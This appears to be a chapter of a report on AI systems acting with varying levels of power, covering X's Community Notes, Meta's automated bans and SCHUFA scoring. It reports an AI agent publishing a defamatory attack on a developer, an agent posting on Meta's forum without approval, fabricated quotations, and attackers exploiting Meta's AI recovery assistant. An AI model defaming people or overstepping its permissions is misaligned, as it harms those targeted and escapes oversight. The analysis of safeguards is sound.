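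It became even harder to tell who had written what when the news site Ars Technica covered the dispute. Its article attributed quotations to Shambaugh that he had never written. He guessed that a chatbot had made them up because it couldn't read his blog, which blocks AI agents. Ars Technica admitted that the quotations came from an AI tool. Readers had little reason to doubt quotations from a named person in a news article, even if they would have doubted an agent's blog.

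### Why deleting a post doesn't undo it

Deleting a post prevents people from reading that copy later, but it doesn't reverse what earlier readers have done. If Meta had deleted the agent's answer as soon as the employee made the change, unauthorised staff would still have had access to the data. Meta had to correct the access separately, and that couldn't make people forget any data they had already seen.

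Beliefs are harder to correct than settings, because nobody has a list of the people who hold them. Someone who read Rathbun's attack and concluded that Shambaugh was a bigot wouldn't be told when the post disappeared. To change her mind, she would have to come across his reply and compare the two accounts. Shambaugh points out that nobody can check every claim they read, while an agent can produce claims with very little effort.

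In the formula for expected harm, reversing an action lowers h only for harm that hasn't happened yet. Suppose 2,000 people read a false post attacking someone on its first day, and another 500 would read it later. Deleting the post after a day keeps it from only a fifth of its readers, and from fewer if some of the first 2,000 have copied it. PocketOS was in a better position, because once Railway had recovered the data, the database was correct again for every customer.

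A retraction can also mislead people. Ars Technica withdrew its article with a notice, which appears in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373*, saying the story "did not meet our standards". Shambaugh asked for a fuller explanation because readers might conclude that the attack had never happened, and he says some did. He also asked GitHub, the site where the agent worked, not to delete the agent's account. Deleting it would have removed much of the public evidence that he was telling the truth.

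Shambaugh limited the damage by publishing his own response, which he spent hours on that same day. He already knew how OpenClaw agents worked and had been careful about what he put online under his own name. He thinks the response worked, at least for now, but that most people would be less prepared. The operator eventually offered him a conditional apology, which The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer* quotes: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

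A delay before publication protects people better than the same delay before deletion. If Rathbun's post had been held in a private queue for a day, the operator could have cancelled it before anyone formed an opinion of Shambaugh. But this operator didn't want to be asked, and so was a poor choice to review posts. A website can let other people decide instead, as the social network X does with outside raters, who determine which Community Notes appear under posts.

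## Community Notes: a model that writes but cannot publish

A Community Note is a short correction or explanation that appears under a post on X, usually with a link to a source. Volunteers called contributors write and rate the notes, and the public sees a note only if its ratings meet X's standard. Since September 2025, AI accounts have also been able to write notes. These accounts have no command for publishing a note, unlike the agent that posted on Meta's forum without approval.

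### Proposing a note

Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. They work on it at SpaceXAI, the company that runs it. An AI account can fetch posts that may need a note, test a draft, submit it, delete it, and read its status and ratings.

X draws the posts from those on which users have pressed a button to request a note, or have replied with a question such as "is this true?" to Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot. It sorts them into four feeds by the strength of these signals. In June 2026 the smallest feed received about 430 posts a day, each with several requests. The largest received about 24,000, and a single question to Grok could be enough to put a post there.

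A new AI account has to pass a test on 50 notes before it can submit notes to raters. Software checks that the links work, that the notes aren't abusive, and that enough of them address the post's claim without adding opinions, but it doesn't check whether the notes are true. Of 65 accounts that started the test, 32 later submitted notes to raters.

X then limits each account's daily output according to its hit rate over the past two weeks:

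hit rate = (shown − rejected) / (shown + rejected + undecided)

Undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings don't count toward the hit rate. If an account has 100 notes that count, with 15 shown and 5 rejected, its hit rate is 10% and it may submit 50 notes a day. With 25 shown and 5 rejected, the rate is 20% and the limit rises to 500.

An AI account is also limited to notes that call a post misleading, whereas a human contributor can write a note explaining that a post is accurate. If a model judges a post to be accurate, it can only decline to write. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a study for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, found that every AI note called a post misleading, compared with 82.4% of human notes.

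This prevents an AI account from vouching for a false post, but the account can still correct a post that needs no correction. Raters said the note wasn't needed in 50.6% of the "not helpful" ratings on AI notes, compared with 42.4% for human notes. One rejected AI note correctly explained where a meme character came from, but the post was a joke. Purnell also describes a developer whose AI writer produced too many poor notes until he gave it a stronger filter for satire and rhetorical questions.

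### Agreement between people who usually disagree

If X showed every note that most raters liked, the larger political camp could decide what appeared. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, explain how the scoring rule avoids this. The group, which includes X staff and outside researchers, proposed that people and AI models should both write notes but that only people should rate them. With simpler letters than theirs, the core of the rule is:

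predicted rating = μ + g + s + v × w

A rating is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". μ is the general tendency to call notes helpful, and g is how generous this rater is. v is the rater's viewpoint, which the program works out from past ratings, and w is the note's slant. The program chooses the values that best fit the ratings, using viewpoint to explain as much as it can. The note's helpfulness score, s, is what remains.

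Imagine a post with a photo of a flooded motorway and the claim that someone took it this morning. Two notes point out that the photo is from 2019, and the second adds a jibe at the transport minister. Ten people rate each note, and eight of them call it helpful. For the first note, those eight are four of the five raters on each political side. For the second, they all come from one side, and the two raters from the other side call it unhelpful. To keep the sums simple, let μ be 0.4, let every rater be equally generous (g = 0), and let the two viewpoints be −1 and +1:

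| Note | Average rating, side −1 | Average rating, side +1 | Slant (w) | Score (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain correction | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Correction with a jibe | 1.0 | 0.0 | −0.5 | 0.1 |

80% of raters like each note, but the plain one scores four times as high. The real program also pulls a score towards zero when a note has few ratings, and a separate filter holds back notes whose early ratings split along political lines. In practice, a note needs about ten ratings before X can show it and about five before X can reject it.

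### What happened to 31,464 notes

Purnell analysed X's public data from September 2025 to March 2026. In that time, 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, and X showed 18.0% of them, compared with 8.9% of human notes. Among notes that received a verdict, 88.8% of the AI notes and 68.5% of the human ones were rated helpful.

These figures are enough to estimate how many AI notes failed. X showed 5,673 of them, and 5,673 ÷ 0.888 is about 6,390 verdicts, which leaves roughly 700 rejections. The exact count is 718:

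| Outcome | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Shown | 5,673 (18.0%) | 35,118 (8.9%) |
| Rejected | 718 (2.3%) | 16,130 (4.1%) |
| No verdict | 22,499 (71.5%) | 312,137 (79.5%) |
| No status yet | 2,574 (8.2%) | 29,066 (7.4%) |

X didn't show 82% of AI notes, but that figure isn't an error rate, because about 97% of those notes never reached a verdict. According to Purnell's summary, most notes never get enough ratings. In the study's own breakdown, however, 7,040 undecided AI notes were short of ratings, and the filter for politically split ratings held back the rest, about 15,500. That filter can hold back a true note about a war because only one side found it helpful. Miller and colleagues looked at undecided notes in June 2026 and found that 54% had fewer than ten ratings.

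The 88.8% isn't an accuracy rate either, because it leaves out every note that the filter stopped and because raters sometimes reject accurate notes as unnecessary. Purnell estimates that, with enough ratings, X would have shown 6,193 of the 7,040 notes that had too few. The estimate assumes those notes were as good as the others, but raters may have skipped some because they were dull or weak.

The comparison with human writers also depends on which posts each group writes about. AI accounts receive posts that users have already questioned, while people can choose any post.

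### AI and human notes on the same posts

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) avoided much of this problem by comparing notes on the same posts. The two MIT researchers built their own AI writer, which used Grok to search for evidence and GPT-5-mini to decide whether to write a note and what to say. It submitted 1,614 notes from November 2025 to January 2026. People wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts, and the two sets received 108,169 ratings in total.

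Here, 18.0% of the human notes were shown, compared with 13.1% of the AI notes. The human rate is about twice the one in Purnell's data, which suggests that much of the AI writers' apparent lead there came from the choice of posts.

Timing put the AI notes at a disadvantage. X gave AI accounts a post only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write at once. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. The median human note received 51 ratings and the median AI note only 22. Fewer ratings mean a lower score, even if raters like both notes equally. A simplified version of the pull towards zero shows why:

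score = n × d / (n + k)

Here n is the number of ratings, d is the score the ratings would give without the pull, and k is the strength of the pull. If d is 0.4 for both notes and k is 10 (both invented values), the note with 51 ratings scores 0.33 and the note with 22 scores 0.28.

To correct for this, Li and Bakker kept only the ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, and recalculated the scores from those 13,721 ratings. The AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, a small but statistically significant difference. With these scores, X would have shown 2.4% of the AI notes and 1.9% of the human notes, a difference too small to show that either group did better. Both shares are low because so few ratings remained.

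Li and Bakker's other checks gave mixed results. Among notes written within an hour of each other, X showed 21.6% of the AI notes and 22.8% of the human ones. When they paired AI and human notes on the same post, the AI note had the higher score in 52.3% of pairs, but in only 46.4% when every post counted equally. On balance, raters seem to find this AI writer's notes about as good as human ones on the same posts, and perhaps slightly better.

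AI accounts can now start sooner. Half the posts in X's largest feed are at most about three hours old when they appear there, compared with ten hours in the smallest. SpaceXAI runs an AI writer, the Community Writer, which uses all four feeds. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed. When it and another writer both proposed a note on a post and neither deleted theirs, the Community Writer's came first 60% of the time.

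### Correct notes wait too

Waiting for raters delays true notes as well as false ones. In Purnell's data, AI notes that reached a verdict waited a median of 6.0 hours for it, about as long as human notes, and one in ten waited around 45 hours or more. Miller and colleagues cite research that found a 46% drop in reposts after a note appeared, but a note can't undo earlier reposts.

The formula for expected harm includes only the harm from errors, so it leaves out the loss of correct notes that go unpublished. Suppose an AI account writes 90 correct notes and 10 wrong ones, and raters approve 20 of the correct notes and one of the wrong ones. Compared with automatic publication, the public sees nine fewer wrong notes and 70 fewer correct ones.

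Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a wrong note does. A missing note leaves a misleading post uncorrected, while a wrong note can discredit a true post and appears to have the backing of people from across the political spectrum. A wrong note can also reach a large audience. In *World's First AI Community Note*, Nathan Young (2025) reported that notes from his early AI writer received more than 700,000 views in three weeks.

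### Helpful is not the same as true

Raters judge whether a note is helpful, so X can show a false note if people on both sides find it convincing. Li and colleagues themselves warn that models trained to earn high ratings may become good at writing notes that sound neutral and well supported but are wrong.

In the flood example, the photo might be from this morning even though the AI dated it to 2019 in its note and linked to a real news report about an earlier flood on the same motorway. A rater who sees a respectable source and a similar stretch of road may approve the note without comparing the pictures.

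The Community Writer's design favours notes that people will approve, so it could favour mistakes that people find persuasive. SpaceXAI trained one of its Grok models on what contributors had found helpful. Another model predicts whether each draft will succeed and discards weak ones, and X's quota then rewards accounts whose notes do well.

Existing studies can't show how often this happens. Li and Bakker found that raters praised AI notes for good sources and neutral language more often than human notes, but a false note can have both. In Purnell's data, 31.9% of the "not helpful" ratings on AI notes called the note incorrect, almost the same share as for human notes. Both findings rest on raters' opinions, and neither study measures how many displayed notes were false. Miller and colleagues cite a study that found 97% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, but that study came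 out in 2024, before AI accounts could write notes.

Li and colleagues reply that people trust Community Notes because of who evaluates the notes, not who drafts them. To help raters catch errors, they suggest having one AI model argue against a note and another defend it, and letting raters judge the arguments. They acknowledge that these models might make the same mistakes as the AI writers. Raters might also accept a model's conclusion too readily (automation bias).

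The Community Writer already has a more specific check for pictures, in which a model compares screenshots of the post and the note's source. If a note claims that a photo is old, the source has to contain exactly the same photo. This should stop the false flood note if the model compares the pictures correctly, but other developers' AI writers don't have to use the check.

### Whether raters can keep up

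An AI account can write notes much faster than volunteers can rate them. Purnell counts 1.72 million ratings on AI notes over the seven months. If each rating took a minute and a half, volunteers spent about 43,100 hours on them, including about 6,900 hours marking notes as unnecessary.

However, AI notes used raters' time more efficiently than human notes. Counting the ratings on all notes, including those never shown, AI notes received 304 ratings for each one shown, and human notes received 908. In June 2026 the Community Writer wrote more than half of the notes shown, but its notes received only 22% of all ratings.

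It saves ratings partly by skipping posts that seem unlikely to get a successful note. It also checks the ratings on its own notes every minute and deletes those that a model predicts will fail, sometimes after only three ratings. Li and colleagues had suggested other ways to save ratings, such as reusing an approved note when the same claim reappears and showing raters only a few of the notes that say nearly the same thing.

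These savings give software more influence over what raters see. The software can prevent a true note from appearing, though it can't make X show a false one. The largest feed covers 73.4% of the posts on which people wrote successful notes, and that share falls to 55.8% after the Community Writer skips some posts. A correct note that its first three raters dislike may also disappear before anyone else can rate it.

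Li and colleagues' plan leaves all rating to people, while Purnell proposes adding AI raters, whose ratings would carry less weight. That would speed up the queue but also weaken the approval step. If the AI raters had the same blind spots as the AI writers, they would tend to approve the writers' mistakes.

Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, argued in May 2026 that power over the notes was passing to a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. Keith Coleman, a vice-president of product at X, replied that people clearly value AI-written notes. Li and colleagues had warned that human writers might lose interest once AI notes became common. Purnell found no clear decline in human notes up to March 2026. Miller and colleagues report that in June, 30% of the posts with a successful note had no AI-proposed note.

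### Collaborative Notes

In February 2026 X introduced Collaborative Notes, which changed who decides what a note says. When a contributor with a good record of writing notes flags a post, Grok drafts a note. Other contributors rate it and can suggest changes, but a model decides which suggestions to adopt and whether to issue a new version. Human ratings still determine whether X shows the note. If a contributor notices a wrong date in Grok's note about the flood, she can suggest the right one, but she can't put it into the note herself. If the model doesn't adopt her suggestion, she can rate the note unhelpful or write her own.

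*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers all 19,146 versions of these notes up to 5 May, on 10,600 posts. The final versions scored higher on average than the first drafts. The model at least partly adopted 37.7% of the suggestions that criticised a source, but only 1.2% of those that expressed a value judgement.

Even so, only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached the public, compared with 14.1% of ordinary AI notes and 9.0% of human notes over the same period. The posts may have been harder or less popular, since 76.5% of them had no other kind of note. A shortage of raters probably contributed too. The median collaborative note had five raters, compared with 12 for the median ordinary AI note and 23 for the median human note. Only 41% of the people who rated a first version came back to rate the second.

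Each new version counts as a new note and has to collect ratings from scratch. De and colleagues suggest carrying over some of the earlier ratings, adjusted for how people who rated both versions changed their ratings. That would save raters time, but if Grok added an error while revising a note, some of the revised note's ratings would come from people who had never seen the error.

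## Meta's account bans: a model that can restrict users

On Community Notes, an AI account can only propose a note, and people's ratings decide whether the public sees it. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gives its automated systems much more power. In 2025 Athenia Rodney, who runs a group that commemorates the end of slavery in the United States, lost six accounts. Meta notified her that its technology had detected a breach of the rules and had taken action. The New York Times covered her case in a July 2026 investigation, which the news site Infobae published in Spanish.

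### How Meta disables an account

Meta has used AI for years to find spam and abuse, alongside paid human moderators, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). In March 2026, Meta announced a gradual move to newer systems built on large language models. By June, these models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests, according to a Financial Times report cited in Wallace's *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (2026). Meta's goal was at least 90% automation for some kinds of violation by the end of the year.

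Meta has disclosed little about how its models reach a decision, but more is known about the penalties that follow. The main source is the Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), its first ruling on a permanent account ban. The Board is an independent body that Meta set up to review its moderation decisions.

Meta can disable an account in two ways. Under what the Board calls "one and done", one grave violation is enough, such as posting child sexual exploitation material or a credible threat of violence. For lesser violations, Meta removes the post and may add a strike to the account. Strikes expire after a year, but as they accumulate the account loses features, and Meta disables it if they reach a threshold. A user can therefore lose her whole account to a single wrong "one and done" judgement, whereas a wrong strike leaves her with a removed post and a mark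 on her record.

On Facebook, Meta suspends repeat offenders for longer and longer periods before it disables their accounts. On Instagram, it only stops them from broadcasting live, which accounts with 1,000 followers or fewer can't do anyway. The Board criticised the gap between this mild penalty and a permanent ban. It also found that one Meta page listed a 30-day restriction after five strikes, while another listed it after ten.

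Instagram users often report that Meta has "suspended" them. This suspension is the first stage of a ban and, unlike a Facebook suspension, doesn't end after a set time. The ban becomes permanent if the user's appeal fails, according to the BBC's 2025 report *Angry, confused and worried about police*.

### Admitted errors and unproven claims

The New York Times asked Meta about five banned accounts. Meta investigated and said it had banned two of them by mistake. One belonged to Camille and Calvin Hanson, who teach English online from Portugal and have nearly a million followers. In March 2026 Meta accused them of fraud and deception. They appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told them they couldn't request another review. Meta restored the accounts and apologised after the newspaper's questions.

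Meta said that the fifth account had broken its rules and that hackers had taken over the other two, including Rodney's. It said it was right to block the hacked accounts because the hackers had violated its child-safety rules. If so, the system judged the activity correctly, but the ban still punished the wrong person. Rodney had received warnings about logins from Seattle and Singapore while she was living in Atlanta. She submitted identity documents, contacted consumer agencies and messaged Meta's staff, but got her accounts back only after the newspaper stepped in. Meanwhile, sponsors who looked up her group, which was 17 years old, found a page with 500 followers and suspected a scam.

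Many other complaints are harder to assess. More than 500 people contacted the BBC in 2025, often because Meta had accused them of child sexual exploitation. FutureFive's *Businesses exhaust options over suspended Meta accounts* (2026), a report by the New Zealand broadcaster RNZ, describes similar cases among small firms. TechRadar's *Meta deleted 20 years of one woman's 'digital memories'* covers a case in Toronto. The table separates what Meta did or admitted from what it hasn't confirmed.

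| User | What Meta did or admitted | What Meta hasn't confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Camille Hanson, English teacher | Restored her accounts and called the ban a mistake | Whether a person read her appeal |
| "Ryan", former teacher in London | Apologised, restored his account, then banned him again | Why it banned him either time |
| "Lucia", 21, from Texas | Restored her account without explanation | Her guess that a photo in bikini tops led to the ban |
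| Stan McDowall, wedding photographer | Said it had reactivated his account | His belief that a post seeking a babysitter led to the ban |
| Jasmine Ault, in Toronto | Nothing about her case | Her report that Meta closed her appeal within minutes |

Meta often reversed bans soon after a journalist asked about them, which suggests that its ordinary appeals had missed errors that a closer look could find. The reversals don't prove that the bans were wrong, since a company may restore an account to avoid bad publicity. In 2025 Meta admitted wrongly banning some Facebook Groups but denied any wider problem.

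No reliable total of wrongful bans is public. FutureFive reports that nearly 67,000 people have signed a petition against them, but nobody has checked each signer's case. A New Zealand ministry forwarded 457 complaints from about 192 people and businesses, and Meta wouldn't tell the ministry how many accounts it had restored. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 514 incidents on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, up from 210 in all of 2025. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) cautions that these records don't prove that each decision was wrong or that AI caused it. Some of the rise may be because more people know where to complain.

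Two large figures are of little use for estimating how often Meta wrongly bans real people. Board member McConnell, in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, writes that Meta disables billions of accounts a year, but most of these are probably fake. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that users produced in a quarter. That percentage covers posts, not accounts, and its denominator includes all the posts that no one ever questioned. Even a rate of 0.01% would mean 20 million wrongful removals if users produced 200 billion posts.

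### Fewer mistakes, more wrongful bans

Meta spokesman Daniel Roberts told The New York Times that Meta's newer AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. He said older AI tools had banned all five accounts. "AI is delivering on both," he said of reducing mistakes and protecting accounts, as worded in English in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026).

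Roberts's point about the older tools is fair, because the Hansons' case can't show that the newer tools make the same mistakes. But the 13% figure compares the newer tools with people, so it doesn't show how much better they are than the older tools. Meta was also still using the older tools in March 2026, when one of them banned the Hansons.

The figures come from Meta's internal tests, which nobody outside the company has verified. Meta hasn't explained what it counted as a mistake or which languages it tested. It later said that the 13% was an average, in a statement quoted in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Employees told The Guardian that the systems often misunderstand context, particularly in languages other than English. Meta's figure and the employees' account could both be true if strong results in English outweigh weak ones in other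 languages.

Even if the figures are exactly right, wrongful bans could increase because, as in the formula for expected harm, their number depends on how many accounts are reviewed as well as on the error rate. Suppose that human moderators review 100,000 accounts and wrongly ban 1% of them, or 1,000. A model with a 13% lower error rate would wrongly ban 0.87%, or 870 of the same 100,000 accounts. If it reviewed 200,000 accounts, it would wrongly ban 1,740. At that error rate, wrongful bans increase if the number of reviews grows by more than about 15% (1 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 1.15).

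Volume could easily grow that much, because a model works faster than a person and costs less per decision. Meta (2026) said in its March announcement that the newer systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it previously covered about 80 languages. It hasn't published how many accounts its models review, so the increase in wrongful bans is possible but unconfirmed.

Catching more violations also matters, because missed abuse does harm. If 10,000 accounts are sending sexual messages to children and human moderators find 5,000 of them, a system that finds 10% more removes another 500. In the last quarter of 2025, Meta sent more than 660,000 reports of inappropriate interactions with children to the US centre that collects them. Some of these reports concern a child in immediate danger. A company that acted only when it was certain would avoid almost all wrongful bans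 but leave many abusive accounts active.

The Oversight Board's case shows how a missed violation harmed one person. An Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers posted two images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta didn't review either threat promptly, although it had restricted the account from live broadcasting ten times. The journalist had to complain to people she knew at Meta. After their first complaint, Meta removed only a post with a sexual insult. It found the threats and banned the user after their second complaint. The Board agreed with the ban but was concerned that someone without such contacts would have had no way to get help.

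### The same wrong flag with four levels of power

Jane Ross-Davie, a nutrition coach in New Zealand, was locked out of her accounts for nine months. She eventually learned that the cause was a post of her toddler running around at the beach. She was glad that Meta checks for such pictures, but thought it could have removed the post without locking her out.

A model might flag a harmless picture like hers under any system, but the consequences depend on what the flag triggers. Suppose a model flags 1,000 accounts for child exploitation, 900 of them abusive and 100 harmless. Reviewers take three days to reach each account. They confirm all the abusive ones and clear 90 of the harmless ones, but wrongly ban the other ten.

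| What the flag does (invented figures) | 100 harmless accounts | 900 abusive accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the account a score only | No restrictions | Active until somebody acts on the score |
| Puts the account in a review queue | 10 banned after three days | Active for three days |
| Limits the account until review | All limited for three days, then 10 banned | Limited at once, then banned |
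| Removes the account permanently | All banned | Banned at once |

A score alone does no harm to Ross-Davie, and a company can use it to study a problem or to see where its rules are unclear. But it doesn't help a child who is receiving messages from one of the 900 abusers unless someone looks at the score and has the power to act on it.

The three-day wait in a review queue gives the abusers 2,700 account-days of further activity. Reviewers can reduce the damage by reading the most serious flags first, but only if the model can identify them. If Meta cuts its review staff and the wait doubles to six days, the total rises to 5,400 account-days. Employees told The Guardian that some teams had shrunk to half or two-thirds of their former size.

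A temporary limit stops the abuse at once, but it also restricts harmless users during the delay, for a total of 300 account-days. The harm to them depends on which functions they lose. The Board suggests a read-only mode, in which a user can't post but can still open the account. A full lockout is much worse for a business. After Meta suspended Stan McDowall, he couldn't stop his Facebook adverts or answer customers, and Meta charged him more than NZ$1,300 for the adverts.

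A short restriction can also do lasting harm if it comes at the wrong moment, because restoring the account doesn't recover the lost time. On 17 October 2026 Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. Meta first blamed unusually heavy activity. The next day it said that its security systems had reacted to a Claude tool reading profiles and posts in bursts, and that the automated suspension was a mistake.

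Fast review reduces this risk. During Brazil's presidential election that month, the electoral court demanded proof that Meta was treating both candidates equally. Wallace reports that Meta listed 17 measures, including human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts. Meta could hardly review every user's case that quickly, but it could reserve the fastest reviews for accounts where a mistake would do the most harm.

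Permanent removal needs no reviewers and leaves no abuser active, but all 100 harmless users lose their accounts unless they win an appeal. Meta notified the Hansons that it would permanently delete all their information. It restored their accounts months later, so it evidently hadn't deleted the information yet. If it had, no appeal could have brought back their followers and messages.

For the gravest accusations, a temporary limit followed by a quick human review seems the best of the four options, because waiting puts other people in danger. For a suspected copyright violation, putting the case in the review queue would usually be enough, since a few days' delay does the copyright holder little harm. Permanent removal on a model's judgement alone is hardest to defend when real people have years of photographs and contacts in the account, and easier to defend for thousands of new accounts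 that all post the same scam.

### When a similar model judges the appeal

Appeals should catch the model's mistakes, but it is unclear how often a person at Meta reads them. According to The New York Times, AI increasingly handles appeals as well as bans. Meta said in March that people would keep playing "a key role" in appeals against disabled accounts, and its Transparency Center says that human experts make the final decision. The Board received more than 750 public comments that met its rules, and many described what looked like automatic decisions. Some users had their appeals rejected within moments. A person probably didn't review those appeals, but the speed of the rejections doesn't prove it.

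If software decides an appeal, it may repeat the error. A model that mistook a beach photograph for exploitation will probably do so again if given the same photograph and instructions. The Board said that appeals aren't effective if they put the same decision through the same automated process.

The problem remains if the second model is different but has similar weaknesses. The number of wrongful bans left after appeals is:

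remaining wrongful bans = wrongful bans appealed × r

Here r is the share of the first model's errors that the second judge repeats. It can be much higher than the second judge's ordinary error rate, because the appeals consist of cases that a model has already gotten wrong. Suppose 1,000 people appeal wrongful bans. If the second model is wrong on only 2% of all accounts but repeats 80% of the first model's errors, 800 people stay banned. A reviewer with different weaknesses might be wrong on 5% of all accounts but repeat only 10% of the first model's errors, leaving 100 people banned.

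New information can also lower r. The Board wants users to be able to explain in writing why a ban is wrong, so that a mother could point out that the child in the photograph is her own. But users need to know which post caused the ban, and many say Meta never told them. Abusers can also lie in their explanations, so the reviewer can't accept every one. The Board therefore asks platforms to prioritize human review in borderline cases, especially for "one and done" bans.

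A human reviewer can repeat a model's mistake. The BBC understands that a human moderator checked Ryan's ban and agreed that he had broken the child exploitation rules. Meta apologised the following month and told him he had done nothing wrong. The moderator may have deferred to the model's accusation, or may have had too little time or information to question it.

When a user files an internal complaint against a decision such as an account suspension, Article 20(6) of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the online platform to decide the complaint under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. This rule doesn't stop a model from imposing the original ban, although the EU's data-protection law sets separate limits on automated decisions.

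The Hansons were running their business from Portugal, so a rejection by software alone would appear to break this rule. But the article sets no minimum time for a review and doesn't forbid staff from consulting a model. An employee who spends ten seconds approving each of a model's rejections could arguably satisfy the wording while catching few errors. Ault, who is in Canada, can't rely on the rule.

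### A support assistant with power over passwords

Meta also uses AI to help people who can't get into their accounts. In March 2026 it began offering a worldwide AI support assistant that could reset passwords, among other things. That spring, attackers used an AI-assisted recovery system to take over other people's Instagram accounts. They asked it to reset a password, and it sent the reset link to an email address not linked to the account.

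Internal Meta documents seen by Isaac and Tan (2026) for *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* show that the attack affected roughly 34,000 accounts. According to these documents, the attackers breached only 20,000 of them and changed the usernames of more than 3,500. This is consistent with Meta's report to the authorities in Maine that attackers had hijacked 20,225 accounts, which Help Net Security covered in *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts*. The hijacked accounts included a dormant one from Barack Obama's White House, on which the attackers published political messages.

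Meta told the Maine authorities that the AI tool had "functioned as intended" and that a bug had stopped separate code from comparing the email address with the one on file. If so, a more accurate model wouldn't have prevented the attack, because the system could start a reset and the check that should have limited this power was broken. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation, ordinary software should have verified every request, however convincing it seemed to the assistant.

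Two-factor authentication, which asks for something besides the password, kept the attackers out of accounts that had it turned on, even after a reset. Meta cancelled the reset links and asked potentially affected users for further proof of identity. It couldn't undo the exposure of private messages and phone numbers, and it said it had no evidence of what the attackers had viewed.

Meta says it disabled the affected tool until it could fix the check. According to the internal documents, Meta decided to pause one experiment, a chat for forgotten passwords, and leave every other product running. Removing the assistant's power over passwords altogether would have been safer, but it would have left more people waiting for help. Meta credits its automated support with a 30% rise last year in the number of users in the United States and Canada who recovered hacked accounts.

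## Credit scores and medical advice: when people follow a model that cannot act

Unlike Meta's systems, which could lock people out of their accounts directly, the German credit agency SCHUFA can't refuse anyone a loan. It sends banks, landlords and other firms a score estimating how likely a person is to pay their debts, and those firms decide whether to offer a contract. SCHUFA uses statistical methods, not a language model, but its scores raise the same question as any model whose output people tend to follow. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that producing such a score can itself be a decision about the person.

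### The SCHUFA ruling

The case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ, after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she thought were wrong. According to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but wouldn't say which details it had used or how it weighted them, because it considered these trade secrets. A data-protection authority rejected her complaint. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU how to interpret EU law.

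The question concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The CJEU treats this as a ban that applies even if nobody objects. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, there must be safeguards, such as the right to have a human step in and to contest the decision.

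SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions. As the National Law Review summarises its position, any harm to the applicant came from the independent decision of the company that used the score. The argument has some merit, because a bank can lend to an applicant with a poor score based on her income and savings, and then the score does her little harm. People make much the same argument for taking privileges away from an AI model.

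The CJEU rejected it because of how banks behaved. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applied to a bank for a loan, a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". The CJEU read "decision" broadly, to include a calculated result that significantly affects someone. It concluded that an agency makes an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

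There was also a practical reason. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to give OQ the explanation that the GDPR requires for automated decisions. The bank couldn't give her one, because lenders generally don't know how the agency calculates scores.

The CJEU was concerned with the share of errors that take effect, which is t in the formula for expected harm. If SCHUFA gave 1,000 people wrongly low scores and banks refused credit to 950 of them, t would be 0.95, even though SCHUFA had refused nobody.

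### When a score is decisive

Under the ruling, whether SCHUFA has made a decision depends on how someone else uses the score. The same score might determine whether someone gets a phone contract but play only a small part in a mortgage decision.

PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes how German courts disagree over whether a claimant must prove that the score determined a decision. A court in Bayreuth presumed that the score had been decisive unless SCHUFA could show otherwise, and awarded the claimant €3,000. A court in Leipzig held that an abstract risk of such influence was enough. Higher courts in Munich and Nuremberg required proof that the score had determined the particular refusal. The Nuremberg ruling, *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), holds that a possibility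 of influence isn't enough.

Four people asked SCHUFA to explain their scores, and a court in Dresden ruled in their favour. Germany's Federal Court of Justice overturned those rulings on 21 October 2026 because the Dresden court hadn't established whether the scores had harmed anyone, according to Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026). The federal judges also made harm easier to prove. Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil* reports that courts will presume a score was decisive if a firm turned someone down soon after receiving it. This helps applicants, who can rarely find out how a bank reached its decision. Timing is a rough test, though, since the bank might have refused an applicant because of her income.

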